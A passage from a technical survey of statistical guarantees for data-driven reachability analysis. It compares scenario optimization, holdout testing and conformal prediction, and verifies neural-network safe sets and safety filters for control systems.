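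*Data-Driven Reachability analysis and Support set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) also reduces the number of samples needed by using a sharper result, the PAC-Bayes theorem from statistical learning theory. The PAC-Bayes error bound depends on how far the samples have moved a probability distribution over candidate sets from its starting point, rather than on the number of coefficients. At ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁹, the Duffing estimate needed 11,000 samples, down from 70,307 under the VC bound, and the quadrotor needed 6,000 instead of 14,587. The user can't know these counts in advance because the bound depends on the data, so the algorithm draws samples in batches of 1,000 and recalculates ε after each batch until it is low enough.

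The same theorem covers functions more flexible than polynomials, for which the VC dimension can be infinite, in which case the older bound gives no guarantee. A version using such functions needed 30,000 samples for the oscillator. *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead calibrates the level on separate samples.

### Why a nonconvex fit has no useful bound in advance

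Scenario optimization counts support scenarios instead of using the VC dimension. By Helly's theorem, a convex problem has at most as many support scenarios as decision variables, but a nonconvex problem can have far more.

Let θ ≥ 0 be a single decision variable to be minimized, and let sample i rule out the values in [i − 1, i). Together, N samples rule out everything below N, so the solution is θ = N. Removing sample i makes the values in [i − 1, i) feasible again, and the solution drops to i − 1. Every sample is therefore a support scenario, although there is only one variable.

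Geng and colleagues consider it almost impossible to prove practical limits on the number of support scenarios for nonconvex problems, and warn that loose limits require astronomical numbers of samples. Problems with special structure are an exception. In *Robust non-convex optimization with structured constraints*, Gallo, Falsone and colleagues derive a limit that is known before the problem is solved, provided the constraints separate the decision variables from the uncertain ones.

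### Reading ε off the finished fit

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, proposed solving the problem first and counting afterwards. Suppose that s of the N samples are enough to reproduce the fit obtained from all of them. Define

ε(s) = 1 − [β / (N × C(N, s))]^(1/(N − s)) for s < N, and ε(N) = 1.

The probability that the fit's missed probability exceeds ε(s) is then at most β.

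The proof resembles the one for ellipses. Fix a group of s samples and suppose the set they define misses more than ε(s). The other N − s samples all fall inside that set with probability at most (1 − ε(s))ᴺ⁻ˢ. There are C(N, s) such groups, so together they contribute at most β/N, and summing over the N values of s from 0 to N − 1 gives at most β. The argument covers any fixed procedure that turns samples into a set containing them, even if the problem is not convex or the solution is not optimal.

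Counting the support scenarios after the fit can give a much smaller ε than using a limit set in advance. Campi and colleagues steered an uncertain linear system towards the origin with eight whole-number inputs. The general limit for their problem was 511 support scenarios, which gives ε = 77% for N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶. They found three, which gives ε = 3.9%, and the count was between three and seven in all 100 repetitions.

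Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024), in *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability*, applied the bound to reachable sets built from radial basis functions. These are bell-shaped bumps, each with a centre μ_i and a width σ_i. The estimated set contains every x for which

Σ exp(−‖x − μ_i‖² / (2σ_i²)) ≥ 0.25,

and the fit minimizes Σ σ_i² subject to all samples being inside. A single bump gives a disc of radius 1.67σ. Two equal bumps merge into one piece when their centres are less than about 4.1σ apart, although separate discs would meet only at 3.3σ, because the tails of the bumps add up between them. The set can thus bend, or fall into several pieces. A clustering algorithm supplies the initial centres.

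With two bumps for the Duffing oscillator, three for the quadrotor and β = 10⁻⁹, the results were:

| System | N | ε | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing | 1,000 | 11.8% | 7 minutes |
| Duffing | 2,000 | 3.3% | 11 minutes |
| Duffing | 3,000 | 3.5% | 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor | 1,000 | 12.5% | 30 minutes |
| Quadrotor | 2,000 | 6.5% | 3.3 hours |
| Quadrotor | 3,000 | 5.1% | 5.5 hours |

The oscillator's ε rose slightly between 2,000 and 3,000 samples. By the formula, the two values correspond to about 6 and about 12 support scenarios, so the higher count outweighed the extra data. In 100 repetitions with 1,000 samples, the count ranged from 5 to 24, and ε therefore ranged from 5.6% to 13.2%. For the run in the table, Dietrich and colleagues report a count of 19, which gives an ε of 11.5%, but the printed 11.8% corresponds to a count of 20.

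They measured size as a width, √(Σ σ_i²), which for 3,000 samples was 1.55 for the oscillator and 27.80 for the quadrotor. If the oscillator's two bumps were equally wide, they would cover an area of roughly 16 to 22, depending on the distance between their centres. The ellipse in the 2026 comparison by Dietrich and colleagues had an area of 19.5, so two round bumps may be little or no smaller than the ellipse for this system. The two bumps also can't reproduce the hole in the order-10 polynomial set.

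The 2024 study also includes a grid method, which keeps the cells that contain at least one sample. One sample per occupied cell is enough to reproduce the fit, so the number of samples that determine the fit is just the number of occupied cells. With 400 cells and 1,000 samples, 67 cells were occupied, covering an area of 16.75, and ε was 25.1%. The problem is convex in its 400 variables, so ε can also be bounded before the fit, but that bound is looser, at about 49%. With 5,000 samples, ε fell to 7.8%, and the computation took 3.5 seconds. The quadrotor needed only 19 cells, but each was 20 metres wide, too coarse to show whether the drone fits between nearby obstacles.

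### One new fit for every sample

For the bumps, the only way to find the support scenarios was to remove a sample, solve the problem again and see whether the widths changed. In a convex problem, it is usually enough to check the samples on the boundary of the set. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) points out that in nonconvex problems a sample away from the boundary can also matter, so a search may have to check every sample.

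The count of support scenarios can be too high or too low. With an exact solver, removing a sample changes the fit only if the new set excludes that sample, so 19 support scenarios in 1,000 would suggest that the set misses about 2% of new trajectories. In a test on 46,052 new trajectories, it missed about 0.003%. Removing most of the 19 probably changed only the point at which the numerical solver stopped. Overcounting makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds.

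Counting too few samples can make the guarantee false. Suppose the fit depends on having at least one of two samples. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither is counted, but removing both changes the fit. Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, say this is almost the norm in nonconvex problems. The search that Campi and colleagues recommend avoids the error by leaving out each sample it finds unnecessary before testing the next. Dietrich and colleagues put each sample back before testing the next, which allows this error. Their published algorithm also appears to recompute only the widths and keep the centres from the full fit, so the count would miss any effect a sample has through the centres. Their values of ε are therefore less certain than the theorem they rely on, although the new trajectories gave no sign that the sets were too small.

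Garatti and Campi also proved that a tighter formula for ε(s) remains valid in nonconvex problems. For 19 support scenarios in 1,000 samples, it gives about 6.3% instead of 11.5%. But it requires that adding a sample already inside the set not change the fit. An exact optimizer with a fixed tie-breaking rule meets this condition, but a solver that stops at slightly different points may not.

All of these refinements still require solving the problem about N more times. In their 2025 follow-up, Dietrich and colleagues kept the same bumps but tested the finished set on fresh trajectories instead of counting support scenarios. Fitting and testing together took 10 to 15 seconds for the oscillator and 35 to 50 seconds for the quadrotor. They also fitted a reachable tube, with one bump for each moment in time. They did not count the tube's support scenarios even for comparison, because that would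 have meant refitting the whole tube once for every trajectory.

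## Testing a finished set on fresh trajectories: holdout and conformal prediction

The bounds so far use the same trajectories that the set was fitted to, so they have to account for overfitting. An engineer can avoid this problem with the holdout method, which tests the finished set on trajectories that were not used to fit it.

### Counting the misses

The engineer fits a set by any method, fixes it, and then draws M new independent trajectories. Let k be the number that end outside the set. If the set's true missed probability is V, the chance of seeing at most k misses is

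Bin(k, M, V) = Σ C(M, j) Vʲ (1 − V)ᴹ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k.

Dietrich and colleagues (2025) take ε to be the largest value of V for which this chance is at least β, a step they call binomial tail inversion. The chance falls as V rises, so a computer can find ε by bisection.

If no trajectory misses, the equation reduces to (1 − ε)ᴹ = β, so ε = 1 − β^(1/M). For M = 1,500 and β = 10⁻⁹, ε is about 1.37%. It rises to about 1.8% with two misses and 2.2% with five.

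The stated ε is too low only if the count k is so small that Bin(k, M, V) < β. Let k* be the largest such count. The probability of a count of k* or lower is Bin(k*, M, V), which is below β by the definition of k*. This argument works for every V, so it doesn't require knowing the true value.

The bound does not depend on the set's shape or the number of state variables, because the test records only whether each trajectory falls inside the set. An interval and a 72-dimensional set output by a neural network produce the same distribution of counts if they have the same missed probability. The earlier bounds grew with the number of parameters because fitting meant choosing among many candidate sets, whereas the test involves only one.

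Testing on new trajectories can give a much lower bound than the original guarantee. The order-10 polynomial around the Duffing oscillator had a guarantee of ε = 5%, but only one of 46,052 new trajectories ended outside it. With that one miss, the holdout formula gives ε = 0.05% at β = 10⁻⁹, which is a hundred times lower, and the test used fewer than a third as many trajectories as the fit.

The engineer must not use the test trajectories to fit the set. If the engineer enlarges the set to include the trajectories that fell outside it, then cites the same test for the enlarged set, the bound no longer applies. The bound also holds only for the distribution that the test trajectories came from, so a wrong wind model is as harmful here as in scenario optimization.

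### Dividing 3,000 trajectories

With a fixed budget, every trajectory used for testing is one fewer for fitting. Dietrich and colleagues tried nine ways of dividing 3,000 trajectories, using the sets built from bell-shaped bumps and β = 10⁻⁹. Seven of them gave these values of ε:

| Fitted on | Tested on | ε, Duffing | ε, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 8.9% | 12.0% |
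| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 2,900 | 100 | 21.4% | 18.7% |
| 2,990 | 10 | 87.4% | 87.4% |

A set fitted to ten trajectories is too small and misses many new ones. A set fitted to 2,990 is probably very good, but the ten left for testing are too few to confirm it, because even with no misses ε is 87.4%. Counting support scenarios on all 3,000 trajectories gave bounds of 3.5% for the oscillator and 5.1% for the quadrotor, and the best splits reduced these by roughly half or more. Picking the best of nine splits after seeing the results multiplies β by at most nine, which hardly matters when β is one in a billion.

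The method also made it practical to bound a whole reachable tube. For a simple linear system with two state variables, the group fitted a tube to 1,500 trajectories and tested it on another 1,500, counting a miss if a trajectory left the tube at any time. There were 138 misses, so ε was 14.4%. The test showed that the tube fit poorly but did not improve the fit.

### Moving the boundary to a chosen score

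Split conformal prediction uses the fresh trajectories to adjust the set. The user first chooses a score, a number that is higher the less a trajectory agrees with the set. For an ellipse ‖Az − b‖ ≤ 1, the natural score of an end state z is ‖Az − b‖, which is 1 on the boundary. The user then

1. fixes a target α for the missed probability,
2. computes the scores of M fresh trajectories, called the calibration set, and sorts them, and
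3. takes the score in position ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest, as the new boundary, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

An order statistic is the score at a given position in a sorted list. A chosen score of 0.9 shrinks the ellipse by 10% in every direction, and a score of 1.1 enlarges it by 10%.

A new trajectory from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking. If r calibration scores lie above the boundary, the new score lies above it with probability (r + 1)/(M + 1), barring ties, and the rule in step 3 keeps this at or below α. This requires only that the trajectories be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent samples from one distribution are always exchangeable. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that a finite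 boundary requires M ≥ (1 − α)/α, or at least 19 trajectories for α = 5%.

### The average and the set actually drawn

Nineteen trajectories are enough because the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. A particular calibration set can give a boundary that misses a fraction of trajectories far greater than α.

To find out how often, give each calibration sample the number u, the probability that a new trajectory scores higher than that sample. If ties have probability zero, these numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A boundary with r scores above it has a missed probability V equal to the (r + 1)-th smallest u. So V exceeds ε exactly when at most r of the M values of u are ε or less, which gives

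P(V > ε) = Σ C(M, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴹ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to r.

This is the Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and M − r. Its mean is (r + 1)/(M + 1), the average found above, and its spread shrinks as M grows. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use this distribution to choose the size of the calibration set. For α = 10%, they find that 1,000 samples typically give a set containing 88% to 92% of new outcomes, which they consider sufficient for most purposes.

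For M = 100 calibration trajectories and α = 5%, the usual rule puts the boundary at the fifth-highest score. The average missed probability is then 4.95%, but it exceeds 5% for 43.6% of calibration sets. The second-highest score reduces that share to 3.7%. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked both rules by repeating the calibration 1,000 times and testing each boundary on a million trajectories. The missed probability exceeded 5% in 44.2% of repetitions with the fifth-highest score and 3.7% with the second-highest. The safer rule made the sets 27% larger in volume. The increase was 39% with 59 calibration trajectories and 3% with 5,000.

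Huang and colleagues argue that the guarantee should hold for the specific reachable set an engineer computes, because the engineer computes it once and then relies on it. Conformal prediction provides this two-layer guarantee, with ε and β as in the earlier sections, if the user picks r so that the sum above is at most β. Lindemann and colleagues also quote two explicit corrections to the position of the boundary, but the sum itself is the better choice because it can give a finite set when they don't. For ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁹, the sum gives a finite set from 405 samples upwards, while both corrections still put the boundary beyond the highest score at 1,500 samples.

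Even at a higher confidence, the guarantee is an average over different kinds of trajectory. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population split 90% to 10% between two groups. Prediction sets that are always right for the larger group and always wrong for the smaller one have 90% coverage. Similarly, a reachable set with ε = 5% could miss every flight in a strong crosswind if such flights make up 5% of the total. Calibration also doesn't ensure that a conformal set is close to the full reachable set in Hausdorff distance, as Liu and colleagues note.

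### The same order statistic in scenario optimization

The conformal boundary is the smallest number c such that all scores except the r highest are at most c. Finding c is a scenario program with one decision variable and r discarded samples, so the sampling-and-discarding bound of Campi and Garatti applies with d = 1 and k = r. The factor in front of the sum becomes C(r, r) = 1 and the sum runs from 0 to r. This is the same sum as the one for P(V > ε), so the two theories give the same set and the same bound.

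O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, proved this link and showed that the bound is exact in this case. They also went in the other direction, using the conformal ranking argument to derive the average missed probability for a convex program that always has d support scenarios. They score each sample by how close it comes to violating the solution or, if it does violate it, by how much. The resulting average is d/(N + 1), the same value as for the ellipse.

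Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, extended that direction to fits that discard samples. Suppose adding one more trajectory would change the fit only if that trajectory became one of the r discarded samples or one of at most ζ samples that determine the fit. A new trajectory can then end outside the set only in those two cases, so the average missed probability is at most (r + ζ)/(N + 1). For an ellipse in the plane (ζ = 5), fitted to 1,500 samples after discarding ten, that is at most 15/1,501, or about 1%. In this general setting, Calafiore bounds only the average. A guarantee for the set actually drawn requires more structure, which the one-variable problem has.

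### Why the observed count cannot set the level

O'Sullivan and colleagues require the user to fix r before seeing the calibration scores. This rules out testing a set, counting k misses, and then using k as r, which would shrink the set until its boundary is at the highest score among the samples it contains. The conformal bound on the smaller set equals the holdout bound on the original set when k = r, but the conformal bound assumes that r was fixed in advance, so this match does not justify choosing r from the test results.

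It is not valid, because which guarantee applies now depends on the data. Suppose M = 300 and β = 5%, and the original set misses 0.99% of trajectories. The holdout bound for the original set is never too low, but the smaller set misses more than its stated ε in about 8.7% of draws. For each fixed r, the bound fails in 5% of draws, but those draws differ between values of r, so an r set by a count from the data can be one for which the bound fails on that draw.

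In their 2026 comparison, Dietrich and colleagues correct for this with a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the statements the user might make. There are M + 1 possible counts, so they allow the statement for each count a failure probability of β/(M + 1). The total is at most β, whichever count occurs. The correction is valid but very cautious. In the example with 300 samples, it allows for a 301-fold rise in the failure probability, but the actual rise was less than twofold. The holdout bound needs no correction, because the set stays the same whatever the count.

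*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) gives a two-sample example of how the mistake can mislead. Each sample scores 1 if its trajectory is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. At the level the paper considers, the conformal set contains only safe trajectories unless both samples are unsafe, in which case it contains everything. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 81%, the set misses at most 90% of trajectories. If 95% of all trajectories are unsafe, both samples are unsafe about 90% of the time, and the set then misses nothing. The guarantee holds only because the set so often contains everything, which makes it useless. In the remaining 10% or so of draws, the set contains only safe trajectories, and a user who concludes that at most 90% of trajectories are unsafe is wrong.

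Coppola and Mazo therefore recommend a binomial confidence interval for certifying safety, such as the one Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The holdout bound is the upper limit of such an interval. Coppola and Mazo, like Dietrich and colleagues, found the mistake in published work on learned safe sets.

### A closed form with nothing to discard

Proposition 1 in the 2026 comparison is meant to give a sample count S and an ε for which conformal prediction and scenario discarding keep the same samples. It states

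ε = (1 + S ln(1/β)) − √((1 + S ln(1/β))² − 1).

For S = 1,500 and β = 10⁻⁹, this gives ε = 0.0016%, far below the 1.4% that 1,500 samples can support even if none misses. The corresponding number of discarded samples is (S + 1)ε − 1, or about −0.98. Increasing S doesn't help, because ε shrinks at almost the same rate. The number reaches zero only if β is above e^(−1/2), or 61%, which means a confidence below 39%.

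The problem is that the proof equates two discard counts chosen for different goals. The conformal count is chosen to make the missed probability average ε. The scenario count is chosen to keep the missed probability below ε with confidence 1 − β, so it must be smaller to leave a margin. The two can be equal only if that margin is less than one sample. Dietrich and colleagues report that solving their equations is numerically unstable, and their experiments don't use the formula. The link between the methods doesn't depend on the formula either, because both methods give the same set if they discard the same r samples, fixed in advance.

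### The Duffing ellipse at 1,500, 15,000 and 72,347 samples

For their main experiment, Dietrich and colleagues tested the Duffing ellipse on fresh end states, with β = 10⁻⁹. They gave the conformal method the miss count from the holdout test and applied the union bound. Averaged over 50 trials, the results were:

| Fresh samples | ε, holdout | ε, conformal | Volume, holdout | Volume, conformal |
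|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 | 19.5 | 19.1–19.7 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 | 19.5 | 19.4–19.6 |

By the binomial formula, these bounds correspond to about 5 misses in 1,500 trajectories and 52 in 15,000, so the ellipse misses about 0.35% of trajectories. The rest of each bound allows for sampling error. The methods differ because of the union bound, which raises ε by 24% at 1,500 samples and by 15% at 15,000. A user who fixes r in advance avoids this increase.

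The group also compared conformal prediction with one-dimensional scenario discarding at a 5% target. They required the conformal set's coverage to lie within 0.005 of 95%, with β = 10⁻⁹, which takes 72,347 calibration samples. At that size the two methods gave nearly identical ellipses. A looser tolerance of 0.05 required only 1,047 samples. The conformal boundary then left 51 samples outside and reduced the ellipse's volume by 3.2, compared with 0.2 for the scenario program.

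Dietrich and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction needs more data than the other two methods for a guarantee with both ε and β, but the experiment used different standards for the methods. The conformal set with 1,047 samples is designed to miss 5% on average. Its missed probability exceeds 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets and can reach 10% while staying within the tolerance. The scenario set's missed probability stays below 5% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. Conformal prediction needs 72,347 samples to keep coverage close to 95%, both above and below. A user who only wants at most 5% missed, at the same β, can put the conformal boundary at the highest of 405 scores. A holdout test also needs 405 trajectories if none of them misses.

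Their practical advice is easier to accept. If the set is already good, a holdout test gives a tight bound with few assumptions. Conformal prediction is more useful when the first set is poor, because it can move the boundary. The one-dimensional scenario program can move it just as well and as quickly.

### The case for conformal prediction

Lindemann and colleagues recommend conformal prediction because it is simple, general and efficient. Once the scores are computed, the method only requires sorting them, and it makes no assumption about the model behind them. The same few lines of code can calibrate a camera's position estimates, a forecast of where pedestrians will walk, or a reachable set.

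Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) add in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* that scenario methods are often conservative and need many samples for high confidence. This is true when the scenario program has to find the whole shape. At ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁹, a twelve-dimensional ellipsoid needs about 3,150 samples, whereas calibrating the size of one that has already been fitted takes 405, plus however many the user chooses to use for the fit. The reduction comes from separating the fit from the test, so the holdout method and one-dimensional scenario discarding achieve it too.

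The freedom to choose the score is a stronger argument. Suppose a guarantee has to cover 50 time steps jointly, with ε = β = 5%. Calafiore shows that separate guarantees for each step can be combined by adding their ε values and, separately, their β values. Each step then gets ε = β = 0.1%, which requires 6,905 trajectories. Huang and colleagues instead give each trajectory one score, its largest error at any step, so 59 trajectories are enough for any number of steps.

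Their choice of score also helps when the controller changes after data collection. They fit a linear model to training data and score a trajectory by how far it deviates from the model's prediction, given its actual starting state and inputs. The reachable set at each step is the set of states the model predicts for the allowed starting states and inputs, enlarged by the calibrated error. The controller affects the score only through the model's inaccuracy, because the prediction already accounts for the inputs.

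Huang and colleagues tested this on a linear system with five state variables and random noise. After calibrating on random starts and inputs, they started the system at a corner of the allowed region and applied a constant extreme input. Their sets still contained practically every trajectory. Sets calibrated directly on the states contained 66.7% or 11.3%, depending on the method, although both had contained about 98% under the original conditions. Their sets had about six times the volume of the directly calibrated ones. A strict guarantee under a new controller would also need a known limit on the model's error, and they leave finding one from data to future work.

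## Correcting a safe set learned by a neural network

The sets so far describe where a system can end up. For a machine that can steer or brake, engineers also need to know the states from which it can no longer avoid a failure, such as a collision. The backward reachable tube of that failure is the set of starting states from which the system fails within a time horizon T, whatever the controller does.

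Suppose a car is d metres from a wall, moves towards it at v metres per second, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². It needs v²/10 metres to stop. At 10 m/s the tube contains every distance up to 10 m, and at 20 m/s every distance up to 40 m, provided T is long enough for the car to reach the wall.

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis finds the tube through a value function. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values inside the obstacle. V(x, t) is the smallest margin between time t and time T when the controller does its best to keep that margin large and any disturbance does its worst. The tube consists of the states with V(x, 0) ≤ 0. For the car, V is d − v²/10. In general, V solves

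min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

where H = max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w) is the fastest rate at which the control u can raise V against the worst disturbance w, and f gives the system's motion. The maximizing u is also the safest control, so the same function provides both the tube and a controller that keeps the system out of it.

### Training a network on the equation

Three cars that must not collide have nine state variables (two for position and one for heading per car), and a grid with 101 points per variable would need about 10¹⁸ points. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an approximate value. There were no correct values to train the network on, so the training loss measures how far its output and derivatives are from satisfying the equation at each of 65,000 random states. A second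 loss term compares the output at time T with the known margin l, because a constant function could otherwise satisfy the equation. Training starts at time T and gradually works back to time 0.

The network uses sine activation functions instead of the piecewise linear ones in most networks because the loss depends on derivatives. On a two-vehicle pursuit problem with three state variables and a known solution, it put 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary. Training took 16 hours for that problem and 20 hours for a three-vehicle pursuit problem with nine state variables.

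Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors are inevitable and make a safety guarantee difficult. A low average loss at random points does not limit the error at any particular state. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) found in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* that plain DeepReach failed badly even on a drone with two state variables and one fixed parameter. It converged to a function with a mean squared error of 7.81 and a safe set that was far too optimistic.

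### Moving the boundary until no start fails

The learned controller offers a way to check the learned value. If the value at a state is positive, the controller should keep the system safe from there, and a simulation shows whether it does. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, turned this check into a correction. Let δ be the highest learned value of any state from which the learned controller fails. Every state with a learned value above δ is then outside the tube, since at least one controller keeps it safe. Finding δ exactly is a hard nonconvex problem, so they estimate it by sampling:

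1. Draw N states uniformly from those with a learned value above the current δ, starting with the whole state space.
2. Simulate the learned controller from each state.
3. If any simulation fails, raise δ to the highest learned value among the failures and return to step 1 with fresh states.
4. If none fails, stop and keep the states above δ.

With one decision variable, δ, the explicit scenario formula gives N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1). Lin and Bansal chose ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 75,683 simulations per round. This guarantees, with confidence 1 − β, that at most 0.1% of the corrected set by volume lies in the tube. The procedure usually stopped after three or four rounds.

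A set in which more than 0.1% of starts fail passes one round with probability at most 0.999⁷⁵⁶⁸³, or about 10⁻³³. A few extra rounds increase the total probability that such a set passes, but it stays far below β. If a single round were enough, 36,823 simulations would be sufficient.

| System | State variables | Learned safe set lost | Failures in a million new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car avoiding a disc | 3 | 0% | 32 |
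| One car reaching a disc | 3 | 10% | not reported |
| Rocket landing | 6 | not reported | 5 |
| Three cars avoiding each other | 9 | 26% | 5 |

The last column shows that the corrected sets still contain unsafe states. If five in a million starting states fail, 75,683 simulations include no failures about 68% of the time.

The number of simulations does not depend on the number of state variables, but a poorly trained network loses more of its safe set. Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training the network for one car after 8,000 of the usual 100,000 epochs. The correction was then δ = 0.37 m, larger than the obstacle's 0.25 m radius. Most errors occurred near a single heading, yet the procedure applied the same correction at every heading. They therefore trained a second network to predict where failures would be worst, divided the states into ten groups by its output, and corrected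 each group separately, which enlarged the safe set by 35%.

### Accepting some failures

A single bad state with a high learned value can remove a large part of the safe set. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) allow some simulated starts to fail and weaken the guarantee accordingly. They choose a level δ, simulate N starts from states with learned values above δ, count the k failures, and calculate ε with the holdout method's binomial formula.

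For the three cars, the strict set filled 56% of the state space with ε = 0.001%. A set that tolerated failures filled 81% with ε = 0.026%. In a million random starts, the first bound allows about 10 unsafe ones and the second about 260. The larger set gives the cars more room to manoeuvre, but a designer has to decide whether that is worth a bound 26 times weaker. If the designer tried a thousand levels and kept the one they liked best, β would still be only 10⁻¹³.

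Under the strict rule, a larger sample of simulations includes rarer failures, so the set shrinks as its guarantee becomes stronger. If the user allows failures and keeps ε fixed, a larger sample reduces the margin needed for sampling error, so a larger set can pass. The set can grow this way until its true failure rate reaches ε.

The simulations can also improve the network. Lin and Bansal retrained it to predict the smallest margin along each simulated trajectory, weighting cautious errors a thousandth as much as optimistic ones. They then tested the resulting safe set at ε = 0.01%. The safe share of the state space rose from 78.2% to 80% for the three cars and from 33.4% to 36.6% for the rocket. For a rocket that also had to avoid no-go zones, it rose from 0% to 19%.

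Feng and colleagues improved the original training instead. For each of many random states, they simulated 100 variations of a control sequence, kept the best, and repeated this ten times. The resulting margins served as approximate training values alongside the equation. They then used Lin and Bansal's verification method with ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶. The verified safe sets filled these shares of the state space:

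| System | State variables | Plain DeepReach | With simulated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus 1 parameter | 0% | 24.6% |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Publisher–subscriber system | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% |

The drone's true safe share is 26.2%, so the new training recovered most of it. The racing car needed more data and training time than the 13-variable quadrotor, which suggests the difficulty of the dynamics and the track mattered more than the number of variables.

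### The disputed step

Lin and Bansal derive their bound twice, once from scenario optimization and once from conformal prediction. In the conformal proof they set the error level to α = (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k is the number of failures they observed. Dietrich and colleagues call this incorrect because α then depends on the observed count. The scenario proof has the same weakness. It discards exactly the k samples that failed, but the discarding theorem also requires k to be fixed in advance.

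The final formula is still correct because Lin and Bansal fix the safe set before the test, so the holdout argument applies. In one test of the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 starts failed, which gives a holdout bound of ε = 0.0265% at β = 10⁻¹⁶. The union-bound repair that Dietrich and colleagues propose for the conformal argument would raise this bound to about 0.0280%.

The safe share of a given set is a single unknown number, so the paper is also wrong to say that it follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. Its claim that a new start is safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1) is false too. If 20% of starts fail, ten simulated starts all succeed 10.7% of the time, and the formula then gives a lower bound of 91% when the true probability is 80%.

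Lin and Bansal do not appear to have published a reply. The dispute does not affect their separate proof of the link between conformal prediction and scenario optimization, because that proof fixes α first and calculates k from it. Their proof came before the one by O'Sullivan and colleagues.

### What the bound covers

The ε in these results is a share of starting states drawn uniformly from the corrected set. It applies to the learned controller, in the simulator, until time T. Feng and colleagues tested four systems, with T set to one second for three of them and 1.2 seconds for the fourth. A car that stays on the track until T may still leave it later, unless the safe set has stopped shrinking as T grows. Lin and Bansal simulate without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work, although DeepReach can include them.

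The learned controller often serves as a safety filter. An ordinary controller drives the machine, and the learned one takes over when the machine is about to leave the safe set. The takeovers therefore happen near the boundary rather than at uniformly random states. Suppose 0.1% of the learned safe set is actually unsafe, all of it in an outer layer holding 1% of the volume, and the filter acts only in that layer. If the takeover states are spread evenly through the layer, 10% of them are unsafe, even though the 0.1% bound holds for the set as a whole.

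Filters can still help a great deal. Feng and colleagues started the racing car 30 times inside its verified set and ran it for 25 seconds. Without the filter, the car crashed every time, after 36 m on average, but with the filter it never crashed and averaged 187 m. From 30 runs without a crash, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 9.5% of such runs crash.

### Testing the filter as a whole

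Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, test both controllers in combination. In their task, which has ten state variables, a car must overtake another while a third approaches. They use 10,000 states from separate trajectories to measure how much the learned value overestimates the safety that the learned controller achieves. They then use conformal prediction to turn these errors into a margin, and the filter takes over when the learned value is at or below that margin.

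With α = 6%, five separately trained networks had violation rates of 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6% in 50 trials each, compared with 46% without a filter. Choosing the network with the highest corrected value at every step gave a rate of 4%, or two violations in 50 trials. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 12%, so 50 trials are too few to tell whether the combination is better than the best single network.

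A larger margin did not always make the car safer, and the network with the largest margin had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that early takeovers put the learned controller in states that were rare in its training. Changing the margin also changes which states the car visits, so the calibration states no longer represent them.

The second stage addresses this by running the finished filter from fresh starting states and counting the trajectories that fail. This covers the takeover states as they occur in use, provided the starting states come from the distribution expected there. The proof again sets α from the observed count, an error that the holdout bound again corrects. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, a 2025 paper, also tests whole trajectories and gives each one a single score, its accumulated violation of the specification.

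Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the margin while the system runs. An error occurs when the learned safety estimate turns out worse than the margin allowed for, and errors make the filter more cautious. After T steps, the share of errors differs from the target α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (Tλ),

where α₁ is the initial error level and λ is the adjustment rate. For α = α₁ = 10% and λ = 0.05, the share could be as high as 29% after 100 steps, and it takes 1,900 steps to guarantee at most 11%. The guarantee also concerns the network's own estimates of safety, not collisions. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee, and in their simulations the method had fewer violations than a fixed threshold.

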